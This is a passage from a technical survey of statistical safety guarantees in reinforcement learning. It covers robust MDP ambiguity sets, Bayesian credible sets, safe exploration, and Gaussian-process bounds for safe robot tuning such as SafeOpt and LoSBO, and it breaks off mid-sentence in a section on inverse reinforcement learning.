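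The two kinds of guarantee require very different amounts of data. With 100 states, 10 actions and δ = 5%, the logarithm in the formula is 79.2, of which 3.0 comes from the confidence level, 6.9 from covering 1,000 state–action pairs and 69.3 from covering all the subsets. A radius of 0.1 requires about 15,800 transitions from every pair, or nearly 16 million in total, and seven-eighths of them are needed to cover the subsets. The number needed per pair grows in proportion to S. Since the number of pairs also grows with S, the total grows roughly with S², as Petrik and Russell point out.

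Most of those subsets are irrelevant to any particular policy. Petrik and Russell show that if the order of the states by value is known in advance, S subsets are enough, so S replaces 2^S in the formula. In the example with 100 states, this cuts the requirement to about 2,900 transitions per pair. Inventory problems sometimes have such an order, because more stock is never worth less, but most robot tasks don't.

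Wienhöft, Suilen and colleagues (2023), in *More for Less*, remove most of the cost without assuming an order. Their problem is safe policy improvement: given a log that some existing policy produced, find a new policy that, with probability 1 − δ, performs no worse than the old one by more than a tolerated loss ζ. An earlier result requires

n ≥ 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2SA·2^S/δ)

transitions from every state–action pair, where V is the highest possible value. With the same 100 states and 10 actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and a tolerated loss of a tenth of V, that is about 26 million transitions per pair. A method known as SPIBB makes the requirement easier to live with by following the old policy wherever data are scarce and changing it only elsewhere. But its own threshold is also too high in practice, so users generally treat it as a setting to tune, and the guarantee no longer covers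 what they run. The users of SafeOpt ended up in the same position.

Wienhöft and colleagues split each transition into a chain of two-way choices. In the three-state example, the first choice is between the first state and the rest, with ten observations. The second is between the second and third states, with the remaining seven observations. The new MDP has more states, up to S²A of them, but none has more than two successors, so 2^S becomes a small constant. The transformation is used only in the proof, so the algorithm doesn't change. The number of samples needed per pair then grows with the logarithm of S. In the example with 100 states, the logarithmic term falls from about 80 to under 20. The bound still requires millions of samples because the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which allows for errors that compound over time, is 400.

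Meggendorfer, Weininger and Wienhöft make a similar complaint about their own field, statistical model checking, which verifies systems by sampling them. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) calls the statistical methods in the field's leading algorithms "quite naive" and proposes tighter inequalities and methods that use existing knowledge of the MDP. More recent work includes *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) and *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

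### Credible sets

A Bayesian can choose the radius from the posterior instead. The usual prior for a distribution over next states is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes and is also updated by adding the observed counts to its parameters. With the prior Dirichlet(1, 1, 1), which treats all distributions over three states as equally plausible, the counts 3, 2 and 5 give the posterior Dirichlet(4, 3, 6).

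Petrik and Russell build the credible set by sampling. They draw many distributions from the posterior, measure each one's L1 distance from the posterior mean, and set the radius to the distance that only a fraction δ/(SA) of the draws exceed. In the three-state example, this gives a radius of about 0.62, compared with 1.05 from Hoeffding's inequality. The guaranteed probability of reaching the third state rises from 0 to about 15%.

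The running example shows that much of that improvement has little to do with the prior. Suppose each trial of the robot passes through the same 20 stages, with one action available at each, and the arm can break the constraint at any stage. The corresponding MDP has 22 states: the 20 stages, completion and violation. The thousand clean trials provide 1,000 transitions from each stage, none of them to violation.

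| Method | 95% upper bound on the violation rate of a run |
|---|---|
| Hoeffding ambiguity set at every stage | 89% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound at every stage | 11.3% |
| Credible bound at every stage, uniform priors | 11.3% |
| Posterior for the whole run, uniform prior at every stage | 2.7% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound on whole runs | 0.30% |

The Hoeffding radius is 0.21, so the worst model gives every stage a 10.3% chance of a violation. Clopper–Pearson bounds, with δ divided among the 20 stages, lower that to 0.6% per stage. Uniform priors give the same figure, because a uniform prior has the same effect as only one extra clean trial. Bounding only the total risk, instead of requiring all 20 bounds to hold at once, gives a further improvement. The posterior for the whole run accounts for how unlikely it is that every stage is close to its own upper limit.

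The last row is lower still, although it uses no prior. A uniform prior at one stage is mild, but 20 of them together imply that only one run in a million will succeed, and the thousand trials don't fully overcome this. For a policy that has run, counting whole runs is therefore much better than building a model. The model is useful only for a policy that has not run, since a count of another policy's whole runs can't be applied to it.

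### Protecting only the value functions that matter

An ambiguity set that contains the true distribution protects every value function, meaning every possible assignment of values to the next states. The update for a given policy uses only one. Petrik and Russell argue that it is enough for the inequality

min over p in the set of Σ p(s′) v(s′) ≤ Σ p*(s′) v(s′)

to hold for the v that the calculation ends with, where p* is the true distribution. The set doesn't have to contain p*.

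This shortcut is valid in a Bayesian analysis because, given the data, the calculated value function is a fixed list of numbers and only p* is uncertain. The guarantee therefore needs only one posterior quantile. In a frequentist analysis, the value function changes with each new dataset and depends on the same errors as the estimate it is checked against. A frequentist bound can cover a single value function if that function is chosen before seeing the data, but otherwise it has to cover every value function that might come up.

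In the three-state example, with a value of 1 for the third state and 0 for the others, the posterior quantile guarantees at least a 22% chance of reaching the third state, up from 15% with the credible set. The Clopper–Pearson lower bound, with the same allowance for three state–action pairs, is 20%, so the prior accounts for two points of the seven-point gain. The other five come from bounding only the chance of reaching the third state, a target the frequentist had to choose in advance.

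There is a circularity, because the final value function depends on the sets and the sets should depend on the final value function. Petrik and Russell's algorithm, RSVF (robustification with sensible value functions), deals with it by trial and error:

1. Start with one candidate value function.
2. For each state and action, use posterior samples to find the level that the expected next value exceeds with probability 1 − δ/(SA).
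3. Build the smallest L1 set that reaches down to this level for every candidate so far.
4. Solve the robust MDP with these sets. If its value function is also protected, stop. Otherwise add it to the candidates and return to step 2.

With one candidate, the set can shrink to a single point. The loop may never end, so a practical version has to stop after a fixed number of rounds and use the ordinary credible sets wherever the test still fails.

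Petrik and Russell compared the methods on simulated datasets from known systems, recording how far each guaranteed return fell below the best achievable one and how often it exceeded the true return of the policy. In the simplest test, one state led to five others with fixed values. With a uniform prior and 200 datasets of each size, credible sets were tighter than Hoeffding sets, and RSVF was tighter than both. RSVF's bound was wrong about 5% of the time, the rate a 95% guarantee permits. The other two were never wrong, so they were more conservative than the guarantee requires. Petrik and Russell drew the true system in this test from the prior, so the result is little evidence of how the methods perform when the prior is wrong.

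Credible sets did less well on RiverSwim, a standard test problem in which an agent swims against a current. With an uninformative prior, they barely improved on Hoeffding, while RSVF was clearly tighter. All the robust methods were wrong 0% of the time, although 5% was permitted, so even RSVF was more cautious than necessary.

Informative priors made a much larger difference. One test modelled an inventory with normally distributed daily demand, where the spread was known and the mean was not. The credible sets were far tighter than Hoeffding's. The prior reduces the unknowns from a whole distribution over stock levels to one number, the mean demand, so the bound relies on demand really being normal. The same held in a model of an animal population with 20 levels and a treatment that slows its growth. Again, no robust method was ever wrong, although the permitted error rate this time was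 10%.

In *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, an earlier and shorter paper on the same algorithm, Russel and Petrik (2018) report that RSVF was tighter than credible sets by almost a factor of two on a similar population problem. They attribute the remaining looseness to the union bound across states, the approximate construction of the sets and rectangularity. The union bound and rectangularity affect both Bayesian and frequentist sets.

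Petrik and Russell tightened the Hoeffding sets in their experiments by treating any transition missing from the data as impossible. The same rule would be dangerous in a safety test, because it would put the robot's violation rate at exactly zero after its thousand clean trials.

### When credible sets are too large

Credible sets can be needlessly conservative even when the prior is right. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with one action that leads to one of three final states. Two have a reward of 0.25 and the third has a reward of −1. The posterior is Dirichlet(10, 10, 1), so the third state has a mean probability of about 5%, and the permitted error is 20%.

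Their credible set has a radius of 0.277. In the set's worst model, the costly state has a probability of 18%, and the guaranteed return is 0.025. Under the posterior, the return has an 80% probability of exceeding a much higher value, which Lobo and colleagues put at 0.17, though an exact calculation gives 0.153.

The set is too large because the posterior leaves it very uncertain how the remaining probability divides between the first two states. This uncertainty doesn't affect the return, since both states give the same reward. But an L1 set has one radius for all directions, so a radius large enough to cover this uncertainty also allows the worst-case model to put more probability on the low-reward state. The posterior probability that this state's transition probability is at least 18% is about 2%, a tenth of the risk the user accepted.

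This gets worse as the number of states grows. Lobo and colleagues prove that, with enough data for the posterior to be close to normal, any credible set extends further than necessary in at least one direction, by a factor of at least

√(χ²) / z,

where χ² is the 1 − α quantile of the chi-squared distribution with S − 1 degrees of freedom, z is the same quantile of the standard normal distribution, and α is the error allowed for one state–action pair. At α = 5%, the factor is 1.9 for 5 states and 5.0 for 50, and it grows roughly with √S. It is the Bayesian counterpart of the 2^S term, and it has the same cause, which is that the set protects value functions that never arise.

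The proposed remedy computes a value at risk directly from posterior samples, without constructing explicit sets. The value at risk of an uncertain return is the level it exceeds with probability 1 − α. For each state and action, the algorithm draws transition models from the posterior, calculates the immediate reward plus the discounted next value under each, and takes the α quantile of the results. In each state it keeps the action with the highest quantile, and it repeats the process until the values converge. They always converge because each update brings any two value functions closer together. Like RSVF, this protects the current value function, but it needs neither a growing list of candidate value functions nor an L1 set that covers them all. It still relies on a union bound, dividing δ by the number of states.

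In experiments at a 5% error level, Lobo and colleagues scored each policy by the return it exceeded in 95% of posterior models. On an inventory problem with 30 states, the value-at-risk policy scored 458, the policy from plain L1 credible sets 370, and the Hoeffding policy 0. Credible sets that weight states differently scored 454, and a competing method with no worst-case guarantee scored 461. On RiverSwim, the value-at-risk policy scored 69, the plain L1 policy 67, and the Hoeffding policy 52. The test models came from the same posterior as the training models, so these scores only measure how the methods perform under a correct prior.

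### Exploring under a risk limit

With a fixed log, engineers can calculate a bound before the robot moves. A robot that learns by exploring must decide at every step whether an action is safe enough, based on what it has observed so far.

C-UCRL, the algorithm in Zheng and Ratliff's *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), uses confidence intervals to limit the long-run average of one or more costs. It estimates each reward and each cost by the upper end of its confidence interval, which is optimistic for rewards and conservative for costs. It then solves a linear program for the best policy that keeps the average costs within their limits. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy it runs satisfies the constraints.

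C-UCRL's guarantee is strong, but it requires a safe baseline policy and known transition probabilities, which many robots lack. Zheng and Ratliff's example is a Mars rover whose movements engineers can predict but whose terrain they can't. Because only the average rewards and costs are unknown, the 2^S term never appears. The intervals are still wide because they must hold at all times. With 100 states, 10 actions, one constraint and δ = 5%, an action with zero observed cost in 1,000 tries still has an upper cost bound of 0.14 at step 10,000, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is nearly twice the Hoeffding bound for the same rewards and costs if engineers checked them only once.

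Mitta, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2023), in *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning*, handle unknown transition probabilities with Dirichlet beliefs. Their agent can see which states within a few steps are unsafe, but it has to learn where its actions lead. For each action it estimates the risk, defined as the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next m steps if it afterwards chooses the actions it believes safest. It calculates an approximate mean μ and variance V for its belief about that risk, and combines them into an upper bound at confidence C:

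μ + √( V·C / (1 − C) ).

This is Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with that mean and variance. At C = 95%, the bound is 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 1.6 for a normal distribution. But the mean and variance are approximations, so the result is a cautious estimate without a strict guarantee. The agent considers only actions whose bound is below a set limit. If there are none, it takes the action with the lowest expected risk. The required confidence falls towards zero as the agent revisits a state, so the bound approaches the mean.

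Mitta and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with a narrow bridge, where each move had a 4% chance of slipping in a random direction. They set a 1% limit on the risk over the next two steps and averaged the results over ten agents.

| Prior | Episodes | Crossings | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformative | 1,500 | 506.0 | 417.9 |
| Weak, overestimates slipping | 500 | 384.6 | 0.5 |
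| Strong and accurate | 500 | 407.4 | 14.4 |
| Ordinary Q-learning with a penalty for failure | 1,500 | 414.6 | 990.5 |

The accurate prior led to nearly 30 times as many failures as the weak one. Mitta and colleagues explain that it correctly put the chance of slipping into a neighbouring unsafe state at 1%, so the agent walked right beside the unsafe states. The weak prior put that chance at 6.25%, and the agent kept one square further away. The agent with the accurate prior was still within its limit, because the limit applied to only two steps at a time and a crossing takes at least 22. When they lowered the limit to 0.33%, the agent with the accurate prior had only 1.1 failures and 421.3 crossings, so a user with good information did better by setting the limit they actually wanted than by exaggerating the danger in the prior.

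The uninformative prior failed for a different reason. The first time the agent came near an unsafe state, every action looked too risky, so it chose one at random. If nothing bad happened, that action then looked safest, and the agent repeated it on every later visit. In one run it chose to stand still and kept standing still until it slipped off its square.

The weak prior's good results also depended on the task. When Mitta and colleagues added diagonal moves, giving the agent nine actions instead of five, the agent with the weak prior failed 14.5 times in 500 episodes, about as often as with the accurate prior. It crossed the bridge only 17.6 times.

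## Gaussian process bounds in safe robot tuning and exploration

The methods so far count transitions between separate states. Many robot settings, such as the controller gains that determine how hard the motors correct an error, vary continuously, so nobody can test every value. A bound for an untested setting has to come from tests of nearby settings and an assumption about how quickly performance can change between them. Robotics researchers often use a Gaussian process (GP) for this. Bayesian and frequentist GP bounds have the same form and differ only in a multiplier, β. But the assumptions behind the two values of β contradict each other, and in practice most users have picked a β for which neither guarantee holds.

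### From a few tests to a bound everywhere

A GP is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel k(x, x′) specifies, before any tests, how closely the function's values at settings x and x′ go together. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, x′) = exp( −d² / (2ℓ²) ),

where d is the distance between the settings and ℓ is the length scale. Settings much closer than ℓ perform almost alike, and a test of one setting gives almost no information about another that is several length scales away.

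Suppose an engineer has tested some settings and recorded the noisy results y. The posterior at any setting x is then a normal distribution with mean and variance

μ(x) = cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y,

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − cᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ c.

Here c is the vector of kernel values between x and the tested settings, K is the matrix of kernel values among the tested settings, λ is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. The posterior variance depends on which settings the engineer tested but not on the results.

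Suppose performance below 0 is unsafe, the prior has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise has standard deviation 0.1. The engineer tests one setting and measures a performance of 1. The posterior mean at that setting is 0.99 and the posterior standard deviation is 0.10. Half a length scale away, the mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.48. Two length scales away, they are 0.13 and 0.99, close to their prior values.

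### How SafeOpt explores

SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, looks for the best setting while trying to avoid unsafe ones. A setting is safe if its true performance is at least a threshold h. The algorithm needs a grid of candidate settings, at least one setting that the engineer already knows to be safe, and a Lipschitz constant L, which is an upper limit on how much performance can change per unit of distance. It repeats these steps, as Fiedler and colleagues describe them:

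1. For every candidate, compute the lower bound μ − βσ and the upper bound μ + βσ, and keep the tightest bounds found so far.
2. Add a setting x′ to the safe set if some setting x already in it has a lower bound of at least h + L·d(x, x′).
3. Within the safe set, mark every setting that might be the best one, meaning that its upper bound is no lower than the highest lower bound.
4. Also mark every setting that could make a new setting safe if its performance turned out to equal its upper bound.
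5. Test the marked setting with the widest bounds, update the GP and start again.

A variant popular in robotics does not use L and treats a setting as safe whenever its own lower bound is at least h.

SafeOpt assumes that its starting point is safe. The policy with a thousand clean trials would be a natural choice, but those trials only bound its violation rate at 0.30%. The error level in SafeOpt is instead the permitted probability that the algorithm tries any unsafe setting during the whole run. A single wrong lower bound can be enough to cause that, so the bounds must hold for all candidates at all steps simultaneously.

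### β for a function drawn from the prior

The Bayesian β comes from a 2010 theorem by Srinivas and colleagues, which assumes that the unknown function is a random draw from the GP prior. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) applies the theorem to safe tuning.

At one setting and one step, the posterior is normal, so the function lies more than β standard deviations from the mean with a probability of at most exp(−β²/2). The union bound adds up these probabilities over all N candidates and all steps. To keep the total at δ however long the run lasts, the proof allots step t a share of 6/(π²t²), and these shares add up to 1. Solving for β gives

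β = √( 2 ln( N t² π² / (6δ) ) ).

With 1,000 candidates, at step 100 and with δ = 5%, β is 6.26. The same tail inequality gives 2.4 for a single setting checked once, so most of the width comes from covering every candidate at every step. β grows slowly because of the logarithm, and 10,000 candidates would need only 6.6. The inequality is also fairly tight, since exact normal quantiles for the lower bounds alone would give 5.8. Amani and colleagues use separate functions for reward and safety, which doubles the number of bounds and raises β to 6.37.

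This β stays valid even though the algorithm picks each setting based on earlier results, because the posterior already conditions on those results. But the 95% is an average over functions drawn from the prior, like the average coverage of the credible bounds in the first section, so the theorem doesn't limit how often the bounds fail for a particular function.

### β for a fixed function

The frequentist version treats the function as fixed, so only the measurement noise is random. No useful bound could hold for every function, since performance might drop sharply between two tests. The proofs therefore limit the function's complexity by bounding its norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS).

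The RKHS contains every weighted sum of kernel-shaped bumps, f(x) = Σ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), and the limits of such sums. The squared norm of a sum is

‖f‖² = Σ Σ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ), summing over all i and j.

With the squared exponential kernel, one bump of height 3 has a norm of 3, and two such bumps far apart have a norm of 4.2. Rapid oscillation makes the norm much larger.

Chowdhury and Gopalan proved in 2017 that if the norm is at most B, the bounds hold for all settings and steps with probability at least 1 − δ when

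β = B + R √( 2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)) ).

R is a limit on the size of the noise, equal to the standard deviation if the noise is normal. The maximum information gain γ is the most that any choice of the same number of tests could reveal about the function. It is awkward to calculate, and it allows for more informative tests than the algorithm may have run. Fiedler and colleagues use a version that depends only on the settings tested. For a noise variance λ of at most 1, it is

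β = B + (R/√λ) √( ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ) ).

Neither formula includes the number of candidates, because the proof covers the whole function at once. The next table applies the different values of β to the small example, in which one test gave a result of 1. It uses δ = 5% and the SafeOpt variant without L.

| Basis for β | β after one test | How far the safe set reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 2 | 0.46 length scales |
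| Frequentist, norm at most 1 | 4.26 | 0.21 length scales |
| Bayesian, 1,000 candidates | 4.86 | 0.18 length scales |
| Frequentist, norm at most 2.5 | 5.76 | 0.14 length scales |
| Frequentist, norm at most 10 | 13.26 | Not even the tested setting |

The frequentist bound is tighter than the Bayesian one if the engineer can guarantee a norm of at most 1, but much looser if the guarantee is only at most 10. In the second case, the lower bound at the tested setting is −0.33, although the measured performance was ten noise standard deviations above the threshold. A second test with the same result would raise the lower bound to just above 0.

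### Why the two assumptions conflict

A function drawn from a GP prior almost surely has an infinite RKHS norm, at least for kernels like the squared exponential on a continuous range of settings. Assuming a bounded norm is therefore not a weaker form of the Bayesian assumption.

To see why, take any N settings and let f be the vector of the function's values there. The smallest norm of any function through those values is √(fᵀK⁻¹f), so the function's norm is at least that large. If the function is drawn from the prior, f is a normal vector with covariance K, and fᵀK⁻¹f is a sum of N independent squared standard normal variables, with mean N. As N increases, this sum grows without limit with probability one. The function's norm is at least the square root of the sum for every N, so it is infinite with probability one.

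Under the GP prior, the frequentist assumption that the function's RKHS norm is at most B has probability zero for any B, because functions drawn from the prior are too rough. The posterior mean is smoother than the functions it estimates and has a finite norm, because it is always a finite sum of kernel functions.

On a finite grid, a typical draw has a finite but large norm, about √1,000, or 32, for 1,000 candidates. Covering such functions with the frequentist formula requires a β above 32, compared with 6.3 for the Bayesian formula at step 100. The frequentist β is larger because the bound has to hold for the worst function of a given norm, whose whole deviation may be concentrated at the setting where it does the most harm. A random draw spreads its deviation over a thousand independent directions, so usually only a little of it affects any one setting.

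### What happens with the usual constants

SafeOpt software uses rule-of-thumb constants in place of the proven bounds. Fiedler and colleagues list published versions that set β to 2, 3 or 4. Under the prior, a β of 2 gives roughly 95% probability that the bounds hold at one setting and one step, which is too weak for the safety guarantee.

They first tested how often the β = 2 bounds fail. They generated 100 random functions on the interval from −2 to 2, each with an RKHS norm of 10, using a squared exponential kernel with a length scale of about 0.14. For each function, they simulated 10,000 datasets of 100 noisy measurements, fitted a GP with the correct kernel, and checked whether the entire function lay within two standard deviations of the GP's mean. On average, the function went outside these bounds for 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets.

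The standard deviation across functions was 3,882, which is larger than the average. The count for one function must lie between 0 and 10,000, so a spread this large means that the bounds failed almost always for some functions and almost never for others. One likely reason is that all the measurements came from settings between 0 and 1. Far outside that range, the bounds stay near ±2 in every dataset, so a function that goes beyond ±2 there violates them every time.

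A broken bound doesn't always lead to an unsafe test, so Fiedler and colleagues also ran SafeOpt. They set the safety threshold a little below each function's average value, gave the algorithm a correct Lipschitz constant, and started it from a random safe setting. With β = 2, 2,862 of 10,000 runs on one function tried an unsafe setting. With the determinant formula, δ = 1% and the true norm of 10, none did. When they set the assumed norm to 2.5, 1,338 runs were unsafe.

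The counts of 2,862 and 1,338 are the worst among 100 functions, and the averages are much lower. In the next table, final performance is the fraction of the distance from the safety threshold to the true maximum that the algorithm covered. The last row is for LoSBO, an alternative algorithm discussed below.

| Method | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that never started | Final performance |
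|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 2.5 | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.8% |
| SafeOpt, true norm of 10 | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.5% |
| SafeOpt, norm set to 20 | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.7% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.018% | 90.9% |

With the norm set to 2.5, the method's average failure rate over many functions is 0.86%, within the permitted 1%. But it fails more than 13% of the time on one of those functions, and a frequentist guarantee has to hold for that function too.

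The valid bound is also very conservative. A δ of 1% allows about 10,000 unsafe runs in a million, but none occurred. This conservatism also kept nearly a third of the runs from starting.

### An assumption that engineers cannot check

The zero in the table depends on knowing that the norm is 10, which Fiedler and colleagues knew because they had built the functions. They argue that, except in trivial cases, nobody can currently derive a numerical limit on the norm from realistic engineering knowledge. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) repeat the point for control engineers in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* and conclude that SafeOpt-type algorithms can't ensure safety in practice as long as they depend on such a limit.

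Testing more settings doesn't solve this, because even noiseless measurements give only a lower limit on the norm, √(fᵀK⁻¹f), and the function may oscillate between the measured settings. Choosing a very large B isn't practical either. In the experiments, setting B to twice its true value stopped two-thirds of the runs from starting, and an engineer who doesn't know the scale of the norm can't tell whether a B of 20 is cautious or reckless.

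The norm also depends on the kernel. A function may have a finite norm with one length scale and lie outside the RKHS with another. When Fiedler and colleagues used a rougher kernel, the Matérn kernel, with four times the correct length scale, some runs were unsafe again, including 943 out of 10,000 for one function. Using the wrong type of kernel with the right length scale made almost no difference to performance. In practice, engineers usually fit the length scale to the data as they go, which the standard proofs don't cover.

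The frequentist GP bound requires an assumption about the unknown function itself, a limit B chosen before any data arrive, whereas the Clopper–Pearson bound requires independent trials with a common violation rate, which testers can arrange. B serves the same purpose as a prior in a Bayesian analysis, and a wrong B causes the same kind of failure as a wrong prior. The frequentist bound has the advantage that it holds for every function within the limit and needs no probabilities for them, but a regulator has no obvious way to audit B.

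### Replacing the norm with a limit on the slope

Some researchers respond by recalibrating the GP's widths on held-out data or by building confidence sequences that tolerate a wrong prior, both of which later sections cover. Fiedler and colleagues instead stop using the GP for safety. In their algorithm, Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimization (LoSBO), a test of setting x with result y makes x′ safe if

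y − E − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where E is a hard limit on the size of the measurement noise. The proof takes one line. The true performance at x is at least y − E, and moving to x′ can lower it by at most L·d(x, x′). If L and E are right and the starting point is safe, the algorithm never tries an unsafe setting, so the guarantee has no error level at all.

The GP still determines which safe setting to test next. A poor kernel or a small β may then slow the search, but it can't make an unsafe setting look safe. Engineers can therefore tune β freely, even during a run.

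LoSBO keeps SafeOpt's bound L on the slope, drops the bound B on the norm, and adds a limit on the noise. Bounding the slope is a weaker assumption than bounding the norm. With the squared exponential kernel, a norm of at most B implies a slope of at most B/ℓ, so anyone who knows B can calculate an L, but L alone does not give a bound on the norm. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. Estimating it from tests on the robot is circular, because those tests have to be safe already.

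Setting L too low is still dangerous. In the small example, with E = 0.2 and a maximum slope of 2 per length scale, the single result of 1 certifies settings up to 0.4 length scales away. If the true slope can reach 4, settings beyond 0.2 may be unsafe. The noise limit can also fail, because normally distributed noise has no maximum. The comparison with SafeOpt favoured LoSBO in one respect, because Fiedler and colleagues calculated L from the true function, adding 10%, and drew the noise from a known range. The experiment therefore shows that LoSBO explores well when its assumptions hold, but it doesn't test whether engineers would get L right.

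A setting exactly at the threshold is safe, but noise can push its measured performance below the threshold and trigger an emergency stop. To avoid these false alarms, Fiedler and colleagues set E to twice the true noise limit in their experiments, which makes LoSBO somewhat more cautious. LoSBO performed better than SafeOpt in the experiments, but unlike SafeOpt, it has no proof that it will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach.

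Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) take a similar approach to reinforcement learning in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, again using the example of a Mars rover with predictable moves and unknown terrain. The algorithm estimates the safety of a place by averaging the measurements from within a fixed distance w. The error bound is the sum of L·w, which covers differences between nearby places, and an allowance for noise. For a map of 1,000 places, a δ of 5% and 100 equally weighted nearby measurements, the noise allowance is 5.1 standard errors. This is close to the Bayesian β values above because this bound also has to cover every place at every step.

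This bound allows normally distributed noise, so it holds with high probability rather than with certainty. The algorithm also checks that the rover can return from any place it enters, which SafeOpt doesn't need to do because it can jump between settings. Murali and colleagues report that the algorithm found nearly three times as many safe places as a GP-based method, with no violations. The computation needed to update a GP grows with the cube of the number of measurements, but it stays constant for this estimate.

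### Learning a robot's dynamics with GPs

In other recent work on safe reinforcement learning, the unknown function is the robot's dynamics, or how its next state depends on its current state and action. The proofs in these papers rely on RKHS norms, and the implementations depart from the proofs in different ways.

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) present the SOOPER algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. It starts with a cautious policy known to be safe. While a new policy runs, SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the cautious policy took over after the next action. When the sum reaches the safety budget, the cautious policy takes over. The proof assumes known Lipschitz constants and a known limit B on the norm of the dynamics.

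To make the estimate pessimistic, SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty at every step, equal to the model's standard deviation times a factor. The factor in the proof is about 15,000 when the discount factor is 0.99, there are four state variables, the cost per step and the kernel are both at most 1, the noise standard deviation is 0.1 and β is 5. Even if the model's standard deviation were only 0.001 at each step, the penalties would add up to 1,485, although the true discounted cost can't exceed 100. SOOPER would therefore keep using the cautious policy unless the model was almost perfect. In the experiments, Wendl and colleagues model the dynamics with neural networks, for which nobody has a norm limit to put into the formula.

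Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoid this penalty in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They randomly sample a set of possible dynamics models and require the policy to be safe, with a small margin, in all of them. The policy is then safe on the real robot if at least one model is close enough to the real dynamics. They note that earlier methods, including ActSafe from 2025, approximated the worst case with heuristics and so lost their guarantees.

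This proof connects the two conflicting assumptions. Draws from the GP prior have an infinite norm, but some of them come close to a fixed function of finite norm. The number of draws needed to get one close enough, with probability 1 − δ, is

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −m(B²/2 + φ) ) ),

where m is the number of state variables and φ is a positive number that grows as the required closeness gets stricter. For two state variables, a norm of 3 and δ = 5%, M is over 24,000 even if φ is close to zero. For one state variable and a norm of 10, as in the experiments of Fiedler and colleagues, it is more than 10²².

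Vignola and colleagues use 30 models in their GP experiments and 5 in their neural-network version. They describe the number their theory calls for as a conservative worst case and find that far fewer are enough in practice. Their main GP experiments also draw a fresh random outcome at every step instead of following one consistent model, which their proof doesn't cover. On a pendulum and a cart with a pole, none of the five training runs violated the constraint. On a real remote-controlled car, the neural-network version stayed within its collision budget, while a version that used only the average prediction had higher costs. Before exploration began, the car was given 25,000 recorded transitions from a safe policy to learn from.

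*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield that checks each action before the robot takes it. The shield predicts where the robot would go if it took the action and then handed control to a simple backup controller. It permits the action only if the predicted states, with a margin for uncertainty, stay safe and end in a region where the backup controller can keep the robot indefinitely. The argument that the GP is reliable relies on the frequentist theorem of Srinivas and colleagues, so it needs a norm limit.

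The program uses a normal quantile instead, in most cases for an error of 0.001% per step, or 4.3 standard deviations. This is a Bayesian margin, and the kernel settings are fitted to the same data. The quantile is correct for one boundary at one moment, but each check covers all the boundaries over many predicted steps, and the calculation isn't adjusted for this. At the end of training, the shielded policies had no violations on any of the ten tasks. Violations did occur early in training, before the GP had enough data to be reliable, which is when a bound matters most for safe exploration. On a simulated hopping robot, the shield overrode the learned policy at every step, so the lack of violations there was due to the backup controller.

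When a proof doesn't cover the program that ran, the evidence for safety is the record of runs without a violation, to which the binomial bounds apply. If the five pendulum runs count as independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability that a training run contains a violation is 45%.

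## Bounds when the reward is learned from demonstrations

All the bounds so far assume that someone has written down the right constraint or reward. The robot's thousand clean trials are evidence that its arm rarely enters the marked zone, but not that the owner remembered to mark everything that matters. People often find it easier to demonstrate a task than to specify it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) looks for a reward function that would explain the demonstrations. In this setting, engineers usually know how the world responds to actions but not what the demonstrator wants.

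The quantity to bound is the policy loss,

loss(π) = V*(R*) − V(π, R*),

where R* is the demonstrator's true reward function, V(π, R*) is the expected discounted return of policy π under it, and V*(R*) is the return of the best policy. Demonstrations alone can't determine this number. Doubling every reward doubles the loss without changing which policy is best, and a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. Researchers therefore usually assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features,

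R(s) = Σ wᵢ φᵢ(s), with Σ |wᵢ| = 1.

A feature φᵢ might record whether the robot is on gravel, and the weight wᵢ is how much the demonstrator likes or dislikes gravel. The return of a policy π is Σᵢ wᵢ μᵢ(π), where the feature count μᵢ(π) is the expected number of steps on which feature i is active, with later steps discounted.

### The feature-count bound

If the demonstrator is optimal, the loss of a policy π is Σ wᵢ (μᵢ* − μᵢ(π)), where μᵢ* is the demonstrator's count for feature i and μᵢ(π) is the policy's. The frequentist approach assumes the worst possible weights, which put all the weight on the feature whose counts differ most, so the loss is at most the largest difference. Suppose the demonstrator's count for gravel is 2, the policy's is 5, and no other feature differs by more. The loss is then at most 3, regardless of the weight the demonstrator gives gravel.

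The demonstrator's true counts are unknown, but averages over m demonstrations estimate them. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, a discounted count lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so Hoeffding's inequality applies. With a union bound over k features, all the averages are within

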